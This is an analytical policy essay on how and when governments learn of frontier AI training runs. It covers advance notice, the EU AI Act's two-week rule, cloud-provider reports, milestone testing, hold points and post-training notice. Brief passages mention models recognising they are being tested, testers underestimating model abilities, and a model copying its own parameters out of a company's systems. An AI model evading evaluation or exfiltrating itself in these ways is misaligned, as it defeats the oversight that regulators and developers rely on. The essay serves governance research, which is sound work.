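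Inspectors' travel time should not be a serious problem. Scher and colleagues want all clusters larger than 16 H100s to be in declared facilities, and suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A shortage of inspectors seems a more likely problem, because many organisations could afford a run of 10^22 FLOP, which takes only about a week on 16 H100s.

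The better default depends on whether it is worse to stop a harmless run or to allow a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues think that a single dangerous model could kill everyone and that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train one. On those assumptions, it makes sense to stop a run if the reviewer doesn't respond. Someone who thinks runs below 10^24 FLOP are almost all harmless would prefer the book's rule, and might also want a limit on extensions.

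Scher and colleagues are less cautious about changes to the FLOP thresholds. The head of their technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approves it. If the two governments took longer than that to agree, a run that a stricter threshold had prohibited could become legal again.

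### The costs of early notice

Because plans made months ahead are provisional, companies may report runs that they later cancel. A standstill period also encourages them to report early and vaguely so that the period starts sooner. They could report several possible runs and choose among them later. The time the recipient spends on runs that never happen would lengthen R for the others.

One remedy is to start the notice period only when the notice is complete and to restart it after any important change. Doubling the chips, which halves the length of the run, should count as important. Restarting the period for every small adjustment would make training impossible. Both MIRI drafts avoid this by having the international body approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes.

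The difficulty of predicting a model's abilities is mainly a problem for approval. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training, so they base their rules on computation. Under their treaty, inspectors also check that the training code uses only methods on an approved list. Inspectors can do this before training starts, but the check works only because the treaty also restricts research into new methods. A country that wanted its companies to keep improving their models would find such a list hard to maintain.

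Because abilities and risks are hard to predict, Belfield asks companies to explain in advance how they will monitor them during the run. The regulator could then approve the monitoring plan without having to trust a forecast of those abilities and risks. This seems the more practical approach for domestic regulation, but it requires the regulator to keep following the run after it begins.

Waiting can be expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the 120,000 chips in the example would cost about $3.75 billion. If the developer writes them off over four years, 30 idle days cost about $77 million, before staff and interest. This is probably close to a worst case, because the developer can send its notice while it is still building the cluster or running preliminary experiments, and the 30 days may then cost it nothing. While it waits, it can also use the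 chips for the experiments and other research that take up most of its computing budget.

A fixed wait is harder to justify for small runs. Thirty days is a quarter of the 120-day run, but about a hundred times the length of a seven-hour run of 10^22 FLOP. A researcher training ten such models, each depending on the results of the last, would wait ten months in total to do three days of training. Standstill periods therefore suit Belfield's handful of frontier runs much better than runs near the MIRI drafts' lower limit, unless reviewers answer most small requests within a day or two.

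Companies also worry about competitors. Belfield accepts that training dates reveal something about release dates and costs, and that a rival might change its plans to get ahead. He thinks the benefits to schools, employers and others may sometimes justify publication, but that companies should share the more sensitive details only with governments. He does not expect this to cause problems under competition law, which is more concerned with companies privately exchanging such information. A regulator can act on a confidential date as well as on a public one, so the worry about competitors is a weak objection to notifying a government.

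The Commerce Department's rule would have kept companies' submissions confidential. Keeping the dates secret is harder between countries. The agency in the book's treaty would not share information about a declared run unless it found a violation. The technical body proposed by Scher and colleagues would pass the information to the United States and China so that each could check it independently. The Chinese government would then learn of an American developer's plans before training started.

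### Bills in the United States in 2026

Most of the American bills discussed in 2026 concern models that a developer is already training or wants to release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. As WLRN describes them, neither bill would require developers to announce a training run in advance.

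The Frontier Act's definitions would make it difficult to add a duty for newcomers to give notice before training begins. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company planning its first run of that size would not yet be a frontier developer.

Other proposals would have the government step in later still. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of very serious harm, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.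 The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the suspension.

The main exception is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary says the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had established rules and a process for reviewing models. This is similar to a standstill period, but it would apply to all covered developers at once and last until the regulator was ready.

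Accounts of what would happen after the pause differ. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) mentions federal approval before deployment. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system for working on advanced AI. It is unclear from these accounts whether a company would need a permit for each run or a general licence. With a general licence, a company could start a new run without further notice unless the regulator's rules required it.

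The threshold is also uncertain. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Commerce Department's figure and less than half of what GPT-4 used. Wilkins says the new department would be free to define "advanced" AI and change the definition over time. A lower threshold would cover more companies and runs, and would probably slow each review unless the department had enough staff.

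The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it. Its prospects improved after the Democrats won both chambers in November, when it was still in committee. But Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will support it, and President Trump has resisted this kind of federal oversight. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes by early January 2027.

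## Notifying at the start of training or when a compute threshold is crossed

A regulator may first hear of a training run when it begins or when it has used a set amount of computation. The European Union has a compute-threshold rule in force, but developers who follow it properly should often have to notify the regulator before training starts.

### The European Union's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose AI models that present "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole European market. The Act presumes a model presents systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

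The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". A provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met".

Lawmakers included the reference to a provider's knowledge because large training runs take planning. They reasoned in the Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, that a provider allocates computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training is complete that its model will pass the threshold.

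Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should estimate the model's total training computation before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider has at most two weeks to notify. If not, it should keep track of actual and expected computation during training and for as long as the model is in use, and notify if the total has passed the threshold or will pass it.

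The guidelines do not say how long before training the provider should estimate its compute. A provider that finishes the estimate the day before training begins can send its notice on day 13 of the run and still meet the two-week limit. The table shows the latest notice date for the 120-day example run of 5×10^26 FLOP.

| When the provider learns that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Latest date for the notice | Computation used by then |
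|---|---|---|
| 90 days before the start | 76 days before the start | None |
| 14 days before the start | The day training starts | None |
| 1 day before the start | Day 13 | 5.4×10^25 FLOP (11%) |
| Only when the run passes 10^25 FLOP, on day 2.4 | Day 16.4 | 6.8×10^25 FLOP (14%) |

By day 13, the run has used more than five times the threshold and about two and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4.

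A stricter reading would rule out most of this delay. A company that has reserved 120,000 chips for a run fifty times the size of the threshold can hardly claim that it didn't know the run would pass the threshold until someone finished a formal estimate. The words "without delay" also make two weeks the outer limit. Notice for a very large run would then be due soon after the company commits to the plan, perhaps months before training. I think this is closer to what the lawmakers intended, but the Commission would have to prove when the company knew, probably from its internal documents. The guidelines also do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

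### What the notice does

Article 52 does not require a provider to pause training while the Commission considers its notification. The provider may argue in the notification that its model does not present systemic risk, but under the guidelines its duties still apply while the Commission considers that argument.

A provider that makes this argument early has to rely partly on forecasts. Under the guidelines, the argument should cover the model's achieved or anticipated abilities, including benchmark scores predicted from scaling analyses. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify again, so a run that grows well beyond its plan can lead to a second notice.

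For the ordinary notice, the guidelines list in particular the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and how the provider estimated it. They do not list the start date, the expected completion date or the number of chips. The Commission could therefore learn that a company's training run is estimated to use 5.0×10^26 FLOP and still not know whether the run has begun or when it will end.

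This is less of a problem for the purpose the lawmakers gave, which was to let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate a model's arrival on the market and start talking to its provider. They were especially concerned about open-source models, because the Act's safeguards may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model. In the example run, notice on day 13 leaves 107 days of training, plus any later post-training and testing. That is useful time to prepare for a release, but the notice comes too late to decide whether the run should start.

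A company that has not decided whether to offer its model in Europe might also argue that it does not have to give notice yet, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission seems to read the Act differently. It treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, and in its answers to common questions it tells providers to notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk". A company with no plans to sell or use the model in Europe may still fall outside the rule.

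### Amendments and practice so far

The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's copy of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to Article 52, so the two-week limit still applies.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may not last. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

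The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers submit notices through EU SEND, a secure platform. The Commission could not fine a provider for a late notice until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

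There is little public evidence of how early the notices arrive. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the date it learned of each one. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They covered security, outside evaluations, monitoring after release, copyright and summaries of training data, but apparently not late notification. The AI Office may also learn of some runs informally, since the European Commission describes regular technical discussions with providers as its preferred way of checking compliance.

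### Why crossing a threshold is a poor trigger

If a rule depended only on the moment a run crosses the threshold, the warning would vary greatly from one run to another. At a steady pace, a run of length D and total computation F crosses a threshold C on day

D × C ÷ F

and the time left at that point is D × (1 − C/F). The 5×10^26 FLOP example passes 10^25 FLOP on day 2.4 and 10^26 on day 24. A run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP that also lasts 120 days does not pass 10^26 until day 100.

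The table applies a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to four 120-day runs and assumes the developer sends its notice two weeks after the run crosses the threshold.

| Total computation (FLOP) | Day the run crosses 10^26 | Days left at the crossing | Days left when the notice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 | 24 | 96 | 82 |
| 2×10^26 | 60 | 60 | 46 |
| 1.2×10^26 | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| 1.1×10^26 | 109 | 11 | Finished 3 days earlier |

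Regulators therefore get the least warning of runs that only just exceed the threshold. If a run of this length exceeds the threshold by less than about 13%, they would hear of it only after it had finished.

Fast hardware makes the gap much wider. The 120,000 chips in the example perform about 5.8×10^25 FLOP in two weeks. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer using those chips could complete a run of up to 6.8×10^25 FLOP before the notice was due. A run of that size would take 16 days and use more than three times the computation used to train GPT-4.

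Real runs also cross the threshold at different stages of training. If they trained at a steady pace, GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP on about day 45 of 95, and Grok 3 on day 3 of 90. One advantage of an old, low threshold is that the largest runs cross it almost as soon as they start. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would spare the Commission many notices about less advanced models, but Grok 3 would not have crossed it until day 26.

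The pace of a real run may also change. If the developer of the 1.2×10^26 FLOP run doubled its chips on day 100, just as the run crossed 10^26 FLOP, training would finish on day 110, four days before the two weeks ended.

The EU avoids most of these problems by also counting from the day the provider knows the run will cross the threshold. In the example run, a provider that skipped the estimate and waited for the crossing would have only about three more days to notify than one that made its estimate the day before training. But in a 120-day run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP, it would have 101 more days, because its notice would be due on day 114 instead of day 13.

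Even honest providers will not foresee every crossing. Suppose a company plans a 90-day run of 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, so it has no reason to notify. On day 90 it decides that the model is still improving and extends the run by 30 days at the same pace. It now knows that the total will reach 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so its notice is due by day 104, 16 days before the run ends. A company could also plan such an extension from the beginning and leave it out of its official estimate. A regulator could reduce the incentive to do this by asking for notice of runs planned at, say, half the threshold or more, though it would then have more notices to read.

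A duty to report the start of training would be simpler. If the developer had to notify the regulator within two days of starting pre-training on any run expected to pass the threshold, the regulator would know by day 2, whatever the run's size. The developer would still have to estimate the run's total compute, but a small error would matter only for runs very close to the threshold.

### Notice from a cloud provider

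A regulator can also learn about a run from the company that rents out the chips. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to report transactions with foreign customers that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for such models.

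The provider would have had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller that rented out the computing power would have had 15 days to tell the American provider, which would have had to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. The report was to include the estimated computation and the expected start and completion dates, which the EU's guidelines do not list.

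Because the 15 days ran from a transaction, the length of the warning depended on how early the customer booked its chips. If a developer signed a contract 60 days before training, the department would have heard at least 45 days before the start, or at least 30 days if a reseller was involved. If the customer already had the chips for other work, and the provider realised only on day 20 of training that the customer was training a large model, the report could have arrived on day 35.

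A provider can recognise many of these cases without seeing the customer's code, because it knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. A contract for the example's 120,000 chips over several months clearly "could" result in a reportable run, but the customer could also use the chips for many smaller experiments or to run finished models for users. A provider that wanted to be safe would report all its biggest foreign customers, and the department would then have to ask each of them how it was using the chips.

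Customers could also divide a run between providers, although training across separate data centres is harder. If a developer trained its 1.2×10^26 FLOP model on chips from two companies, each would see only 6×10^25 FLOP, and perhaps neither would report. A much larger gap is that the proposal did not cover American customers or developers that own their chips.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the proposal, and Executive Order 14110, the basis for the proposal's AI reporting duty, has been revoked. Reports from cloud providers would still be useful, mainly as a check on developers' own notices. A cloud provider has less reason than the developer to hide a run, although it may not want to upset a large customer. If only one of them reported a run, the regulator would know that the other's notice was missing.

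### When further training counts as a new start

Developers often continue training from an old checkpoint or add another round of reinforcement learning (RL). Whether this requires a new notice depends on how the rule counts compute.

The EU counts all of a model's training together, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a checkpoint has already used 9×10^24 FLOP, another 10^24 is enough to reach the threshold. On the example's chips, at the 10% utilisation assumed earlier for RL, this takes about a day, so the training may well finish before the two-week notification period ends.

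Adding together the compute from all of a model's training jobs stops a developer from avoiding notice by splitting a run. Suppose a rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold counted each job separately, and a developer divided a 1.2×10^26 FLOP run into two equal 60-day jobs. Neither job would cross the threshold. If the rule added them together, the model would cross it on day 40 of the second job.

The drawback is that a model crosses the threshold only once. After the first notice, a provider could apparently use another 10^26 FLOP on RL, ten times the EU threshold, without having to notify again under Article 52. That would take about 96 days on the example's chips. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, the Commission's approach would appear to treat all of them as one model. The provider's other duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle, but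 the Commission no longer learns from the notice when a large new run begins.

The guidelines suggest treating a different company that modifies the model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, that is about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, which would take the example's chips 40 days at the original speed. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which the same chips reach in 19 hours. Two companies doing identical work could therefore have to notify at very different times if one knew more about the original model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test.

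Preliminary runs also make it unclear when training starts. The guidelines say that a large pre-training run may follow smaller experimental ones, but not how small these must be. If a company's preliminary run were almost as large as its main one, as Microsoft AI's was, and both passed the threshold, a regulator could reasonably expect notice of each. A rule on notice at the start of training should therefore cover every run above the threshold, whether or not the developer intends to release the result, and every later addition above a set size.

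### What the regulator gains by hearing later

Once training has begun, the recipient knows that the run is real. If developers announced 20 runs in a year and started 12, a regulator that began a review at each announcement would do some work on 8 runs that never happened. It could avoid that work by waiting until training started, but its reviews of the other 12 would then begin late, with the runs already under way.

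A notice at this stage can also give more accurate details than one based on plans. The developer has installed its chips, settled most of its training recipe and chosen its site, so inspectors know where to go. After a week or two of training, it can measure its actual utilisation and give a more reliable completion date. It can still add chips during the run, but installed hardware is harder to change than a plan.

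The EU's guidelines let a provider wait until almost two weeks into a run to give notice, but don't require any of these better details. With the response times assumed earlier, giving notice on day 1 instead of day 14 would raise the chance of acting before the example run is complete from 63% to 74%.

A notice of intent followed by a short confirmation when training starts would be better. The confirmation needs only the date, the site, the number of chips and the expected completion date, all of which the developer already knows, so it could be due within a day or two. The regulator could prepare during the planning stage and save its most expensive work, such as sending inspectors, for runs that have begun.

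## Reporting at milestones during training

Milestone reports give the recipient evidence that did not exist when training began, such as test results from a checkpoint. The trigger for a report can be a date, an amount of computation or a measured ability. The choice of trigger determines how far a run can go between reports and how easily the developer can delay one.

### Calendar dates

Under a calendar rule, a developer reports every month or quarter, as the US Commerce Department proposed for training plans. A monthly report could give the computation used so far, the number of chips, the expected completion date and any recent test results. The recipient knows when each report is due, so it notices at once if one doesn't arrive.

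Monthly reports can cover very different amounts of training. The example run uses 1.25×10^26 FLOP every 30 days, about six times GPT-4's total, and would use twice that if the developer doubled its chips. On the original hardware, the developer could start and finish a separate run of 10^26 FLOP between two reports. Although the reporting date is fixed, the developer can schedule work around it, for example by starting a large reinforcement learning (RL) run the day after a report.

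### Amounts of computation

If the developer reports at each quarter of the planned computation, its reports on the example run come every 30 days. If it doubles the number of chips, the reports come every 15 days, and it still cannot do more than a quarter of the run without reporting.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both counted in multiples instead. One reason to do so is that, according to scaling laws, each fourfold increase in computation tends to reduce a model's loss by a similar proportion, while an extra 10^25 FLOP matters much more to a small model than to a large one. But the gaps between reports then grow during training, as the table shows for the 120-day run.

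| A report is due at | Days of the reports before completion | Longest time without a report | Computation still to come after the last of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quarter of the planned total | 30, 60, 90 | 30 days | 25% |
| Each doubling from 10^25 FLOP | 2, 5, 10, 19, 38, 77 | 43 days | 36% |
| Each fourfold increase from 10^25 FLOP | 2, 10, 38 | 82 days | 68% |

The fourfold rule produces three reports in the first 38 days, while the model is at its weakest. The next would be due at 6.4×10^26 FLOP, but the run ends before then. For runs of other sizes, the share of compute used after the last report depends on where the run ends, and can be almost 75% under a fourfold rule and almost 50% under a doubling rule.

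FLOP triggers work badly for RL because RL uses little computation per day. Suppose the developer adds the 48-day RL phase described earlier, bringing the total to 5.5×10^26 FLOP and 168 days. Reports at 25%, 50% and 75% of the new FLOP total would fall on days 33, 66 and 99. The recipient would then get no report for 69 days, including the whole RL phase. A rule could avoid this by requiring a report after a set amount of computation or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

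The developer also sets the planned total, so it could delay reports by overstating it. If it declared 10^27 FLOP for the example run, the first report would come on day 60 and the second on day 120, when training ended. Requiring a report at every 10^26 FLOP would close this loophole, because reports would come every 24 days whatever total the developer declared. The regulator would still need a way to check the developer's count.

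### Measured abilities

A trigger based on a model's abilities is tied directly to the danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses one for OpenAI's own safeguards. If a model reaches the High level in a category such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs them during development.

A developer can report an ability only after testing for it, so a trigger based on abilities also needs a testing schedule, set by date or by amount of computation. If the developer in the example tests a checkpoint at each quarter of the run, and a dangerous ability appears on day 31, the developer will not find out until day 60 at the earliest.

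The developer can shift the reporting date more easily under this trigger than under the others, by testing rarely, making too little effort to bring out the model's best performance, or taking a long time to decide what a result means. A rule can limit the last of these by requiring the developer to act while the result is still in doubt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, required the company to treat a model as having crossed an ability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Similarly, after OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

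### What a checkpoint test can show

If a checkpoint can carry out a dangerous task, the finished model probably can too. The developer may later train the model to refuse, but in the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) thought that someone with the parameters could almost certainly undo that training for less than 1% of what the model originally cost to train.

A checkpoint that fails the task is weaker evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the example run will produce a certain dangerous ability, which is equally likely to appear at any point in the run, and that the test always detects the ability if it is present. If the checkpoint from day 30 fails the test, the chance that the finished model will have the ability falls only to 16%. A failure on day 60 lowers it to 11%, and one on day 90 to 6%, but by then only 30 days of training remain. These numbers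 are made up, but a regulator will always face a similar choice between better evidence and more time.

Real tests miss some abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy said a checkpoint may look weaker than the finished model because it has not been through all its fine-tuning, and because performance may not rise in proportion to computation in the middle of training. Developers also usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of pre-training, which tends to produce an improvement that earlier checkpoints lack.

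Developers can partly address this by briefly post-training the checkpoint before testing it. Anthropic promised to do so, and its definition of a dangerous model included abilities that post-training could bring out for less than 1% of the total training cost. For the example run, 1% of the computation is 5×10^24 FLOP, which would take the whole cluster about five days at the 10% utilisation assumed for RL.

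This cannot reproduce the effect of months of RL. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* found that checkpoints helped to predict improvement, so they are worth testing throughout post-training. But if OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis claims, a regulator would have learned little about GPT-5 by testing GPT-4o's base model. Anthropic had no good measure of the gains from post-training. Its 2025 policy tracked them by time, requiring new tests once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

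Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. By February 2026, the company was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that even finished models could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and it said its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. A regulator should expect at least as much uncertainty about a model that is still changing.

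### The EU's trigger points

AI companies already produce much of the evidence that a milestone report would contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that companies' policies typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. The EU has built on this practice but leaves the timing to the developer.

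Providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these models, a provider runs "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The provider can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things, but must describe and justify its choice in a written framework.

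A provider must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. If a new provider notified the Commission on day 13 of the example run, as the two-week limit may allow, the Office might not see the framework until day 48. If the provider had chosen to test at each fourfold increase from 10^25 FLOP, all its tests during the run would have been due by then. An established provider will usually have a framework before the run starts, so the Office can know its trigger points in advance.

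Under the Code, the provider includes the relevant results from its trigger points in a Model Report to the AI Office, which is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The provider does not have to send results at each trigger point, so the Office may not hear of a worrying result on day 30 until months later, even if that result leads the provider to carry out a fuller assessment.

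Two other duties can give the Office earlier notice. The provider's framework must include an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. This is in effect a forecast of the next ability milestone, though the provider can give it as a range or a probability distribution. The provider must also report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, but these reports come only after something has gone wrong. It has five days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which the model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. For a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it has two days.

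A company's framework may also have few provisions for models still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the EU's rules and a Californian law, applies its risk assessment to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The assessment may not cover a checkpoint that has not yet been deployed.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger and its replacement

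From September 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic's policy promised tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including partway through a training run. It also promised tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more FLOP. Anthropic estimated it from measures of performance such as loss, so the compute trigger depended partly on a model's ability.

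Anthropic wanted to continue training while it tested, so it aimed to make its tests give a warning when a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after one test and has almost four times as much effective compute by the next. At that point, it would need only about 1.5 times its current effective compute to become dangerous. In the example run, treating FLOP as effective compute, a test on day 38 would leave 19 days before that happened, and a test on day 10 would leave only 5. The 2025 version of the policy allowed about a month for testing and a decision, so Anthropic would have had to pause such a run to be sure of deciding in time.

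Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to provide this margin, and that existing techniques could not predict its size with confidence. It had also finished its latest tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. If a six-month interval were the only trigger for testing, a developer could complete the 120-day run and its 48 days of RL without testing either.

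Others thought a fourfold increase was too large. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Another post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, preferred this interval because in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computation. The post inferred that something else could change a model's risks within a threefold increase. That is possible, but one ability is weak evidence for any particular interval.

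When a run reaches a compute trigger depends on the starting point as well as the multiple. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured the fourfold increase from the last model that had been comprehensively assessed. If that model had used 10^26 FLOP, the example run would reach the trigger on day 96, and a month of testing would end on day 126, after pre-training was complete. If it had used more than 1.25×10^26 FLOP, the run would never reach the trigger. Better algorithms would make these dates earlier.

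People outside Anthropic generally learned the results later. The 2023 policy required the company to share them promptly with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, and to publish them after deployment where possible. In 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided what the results meant. They would probably consult outside experts first on high-stakes questions, but the policy did not guarantee it.

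Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this system with regular public reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internally deployed models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through misaligned behaviour or automated research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

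The public can therefore learn about some models before their release, an improvement on the old policy. But a Risk Report doesn't have to cover a model still in training unless Anthropic is also using it internally, so a report published on day 60 of the example run could omit the run. The 30 days also start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when its staff start using the model, so a slow internal assessment delays publication.

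### Reports and hold points

An ordinary milestone report does not slow the run. If the regulator takes 30 days to examine the report from day 30 of the example run, the developer will have done another quarter of the training by the time the regulator replies.

At a hold point, the developer must stop training until it has permission to continue or has met some condition. The regulator can then take longer without the model getting more capable. Checkpoints make pausing technically easy, but waiting can be expensive. Three holds of 30 days each would stretch the example run from 120 days to 210. On the earlier estimate of $77 million for 30 idle days, they would cost about $230 million, less whatever the developer gained by using the chips for other work.

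One compromise is to let training continue during the review, but only as far as the next milestone. The developer would save a checkpoint on day 30 and could not train past day 60 until the regulator approved that checkpoint. A review of up to 30 days would not delay the run, and one of 45 days would delay it by 15. The model could still get ahead of the last approved checkpoint by as much as half the run. For example, the developer could reach day 90 with only the day-30 checkpoint approved. The compromise works poorly with fourfold spacing, because the developer could do the last 68% of the example run without reaching another milestone.

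So far, companies have mostly set hold points for themselves. If a model in pre-training became as capable as an earlier model that needed stronger security, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to pause pre-training until that security was in place. Companies that sign the EU's Code promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but each company judges this by its own written criteria. Its framework has to state whether governments have any influence on the decision, so a company can apparently answer that they have none.

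In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. It also introduced a much faster hold. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring raises a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No outside regulator could respond that quickly, so the company itself has to impose any hold on this timescale.

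On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for RL training. Under these guidelines, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and have a system that can pause a run automatically. In the longer term, OpenAI wants developers to make a safety case for training, the kind of structured argument that Belfield suggests regulators might require before a run.

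A safety case for continuing a run is harder to make than one for deployment, because the model will have changed by the end of the run. A developer could more easily defend a case that covered training only up to the next milestone, and could then make a new case with the latest test results. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" rather than a firm requirement, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

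By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as one of the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage. The three stages are research (which includes training), use by OpenAI's employees, and release. A review between stages would not interrupt a training run, but OpenAI says it also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

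OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as reviewers. A government that wanted to know earlier could require OpenAI to send it each safety case on the same day the reviewers receive it. This would not add tests or delay the run, but the government would need a separate power to make OpenAI wait for the government's answer.

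## Reporting after training is complete

A notice sent after training is complete arrives too late to prevent the model's creation. The recipient may still be able to test the model, make the developer protect it from theft, restrict its use or release, or order its deletion. These options depend on what the developer has done with the model since training ended.

Waiting until training is complete helps testing the most. Testers no longer have to guess how a checkpoint will develop, and inspectors can compare the developer's account with records saved during the run. Slow tests are also less of a problem than during training, because the model does not become more capable while they run unless the developer trains it further.

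Developers, however, need good security in place from the start, not just once a finished model is reported. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about 27 minutes. A regulator that hears of the model days later can ask for better protection, but someone could already have copied it by then.

Deletion works only if the developer deletes every copy, including checkpoints and backups. Even then, the developer has the code and data to train the model again. Microsoft AI made its pre-training deterministic, so it could in principle recreate an identical pre-trained model. For the 120-day example run, deletion would delay the developer by about four months, or about two if it doubled its chips, unless the regulator also prevented a new run.

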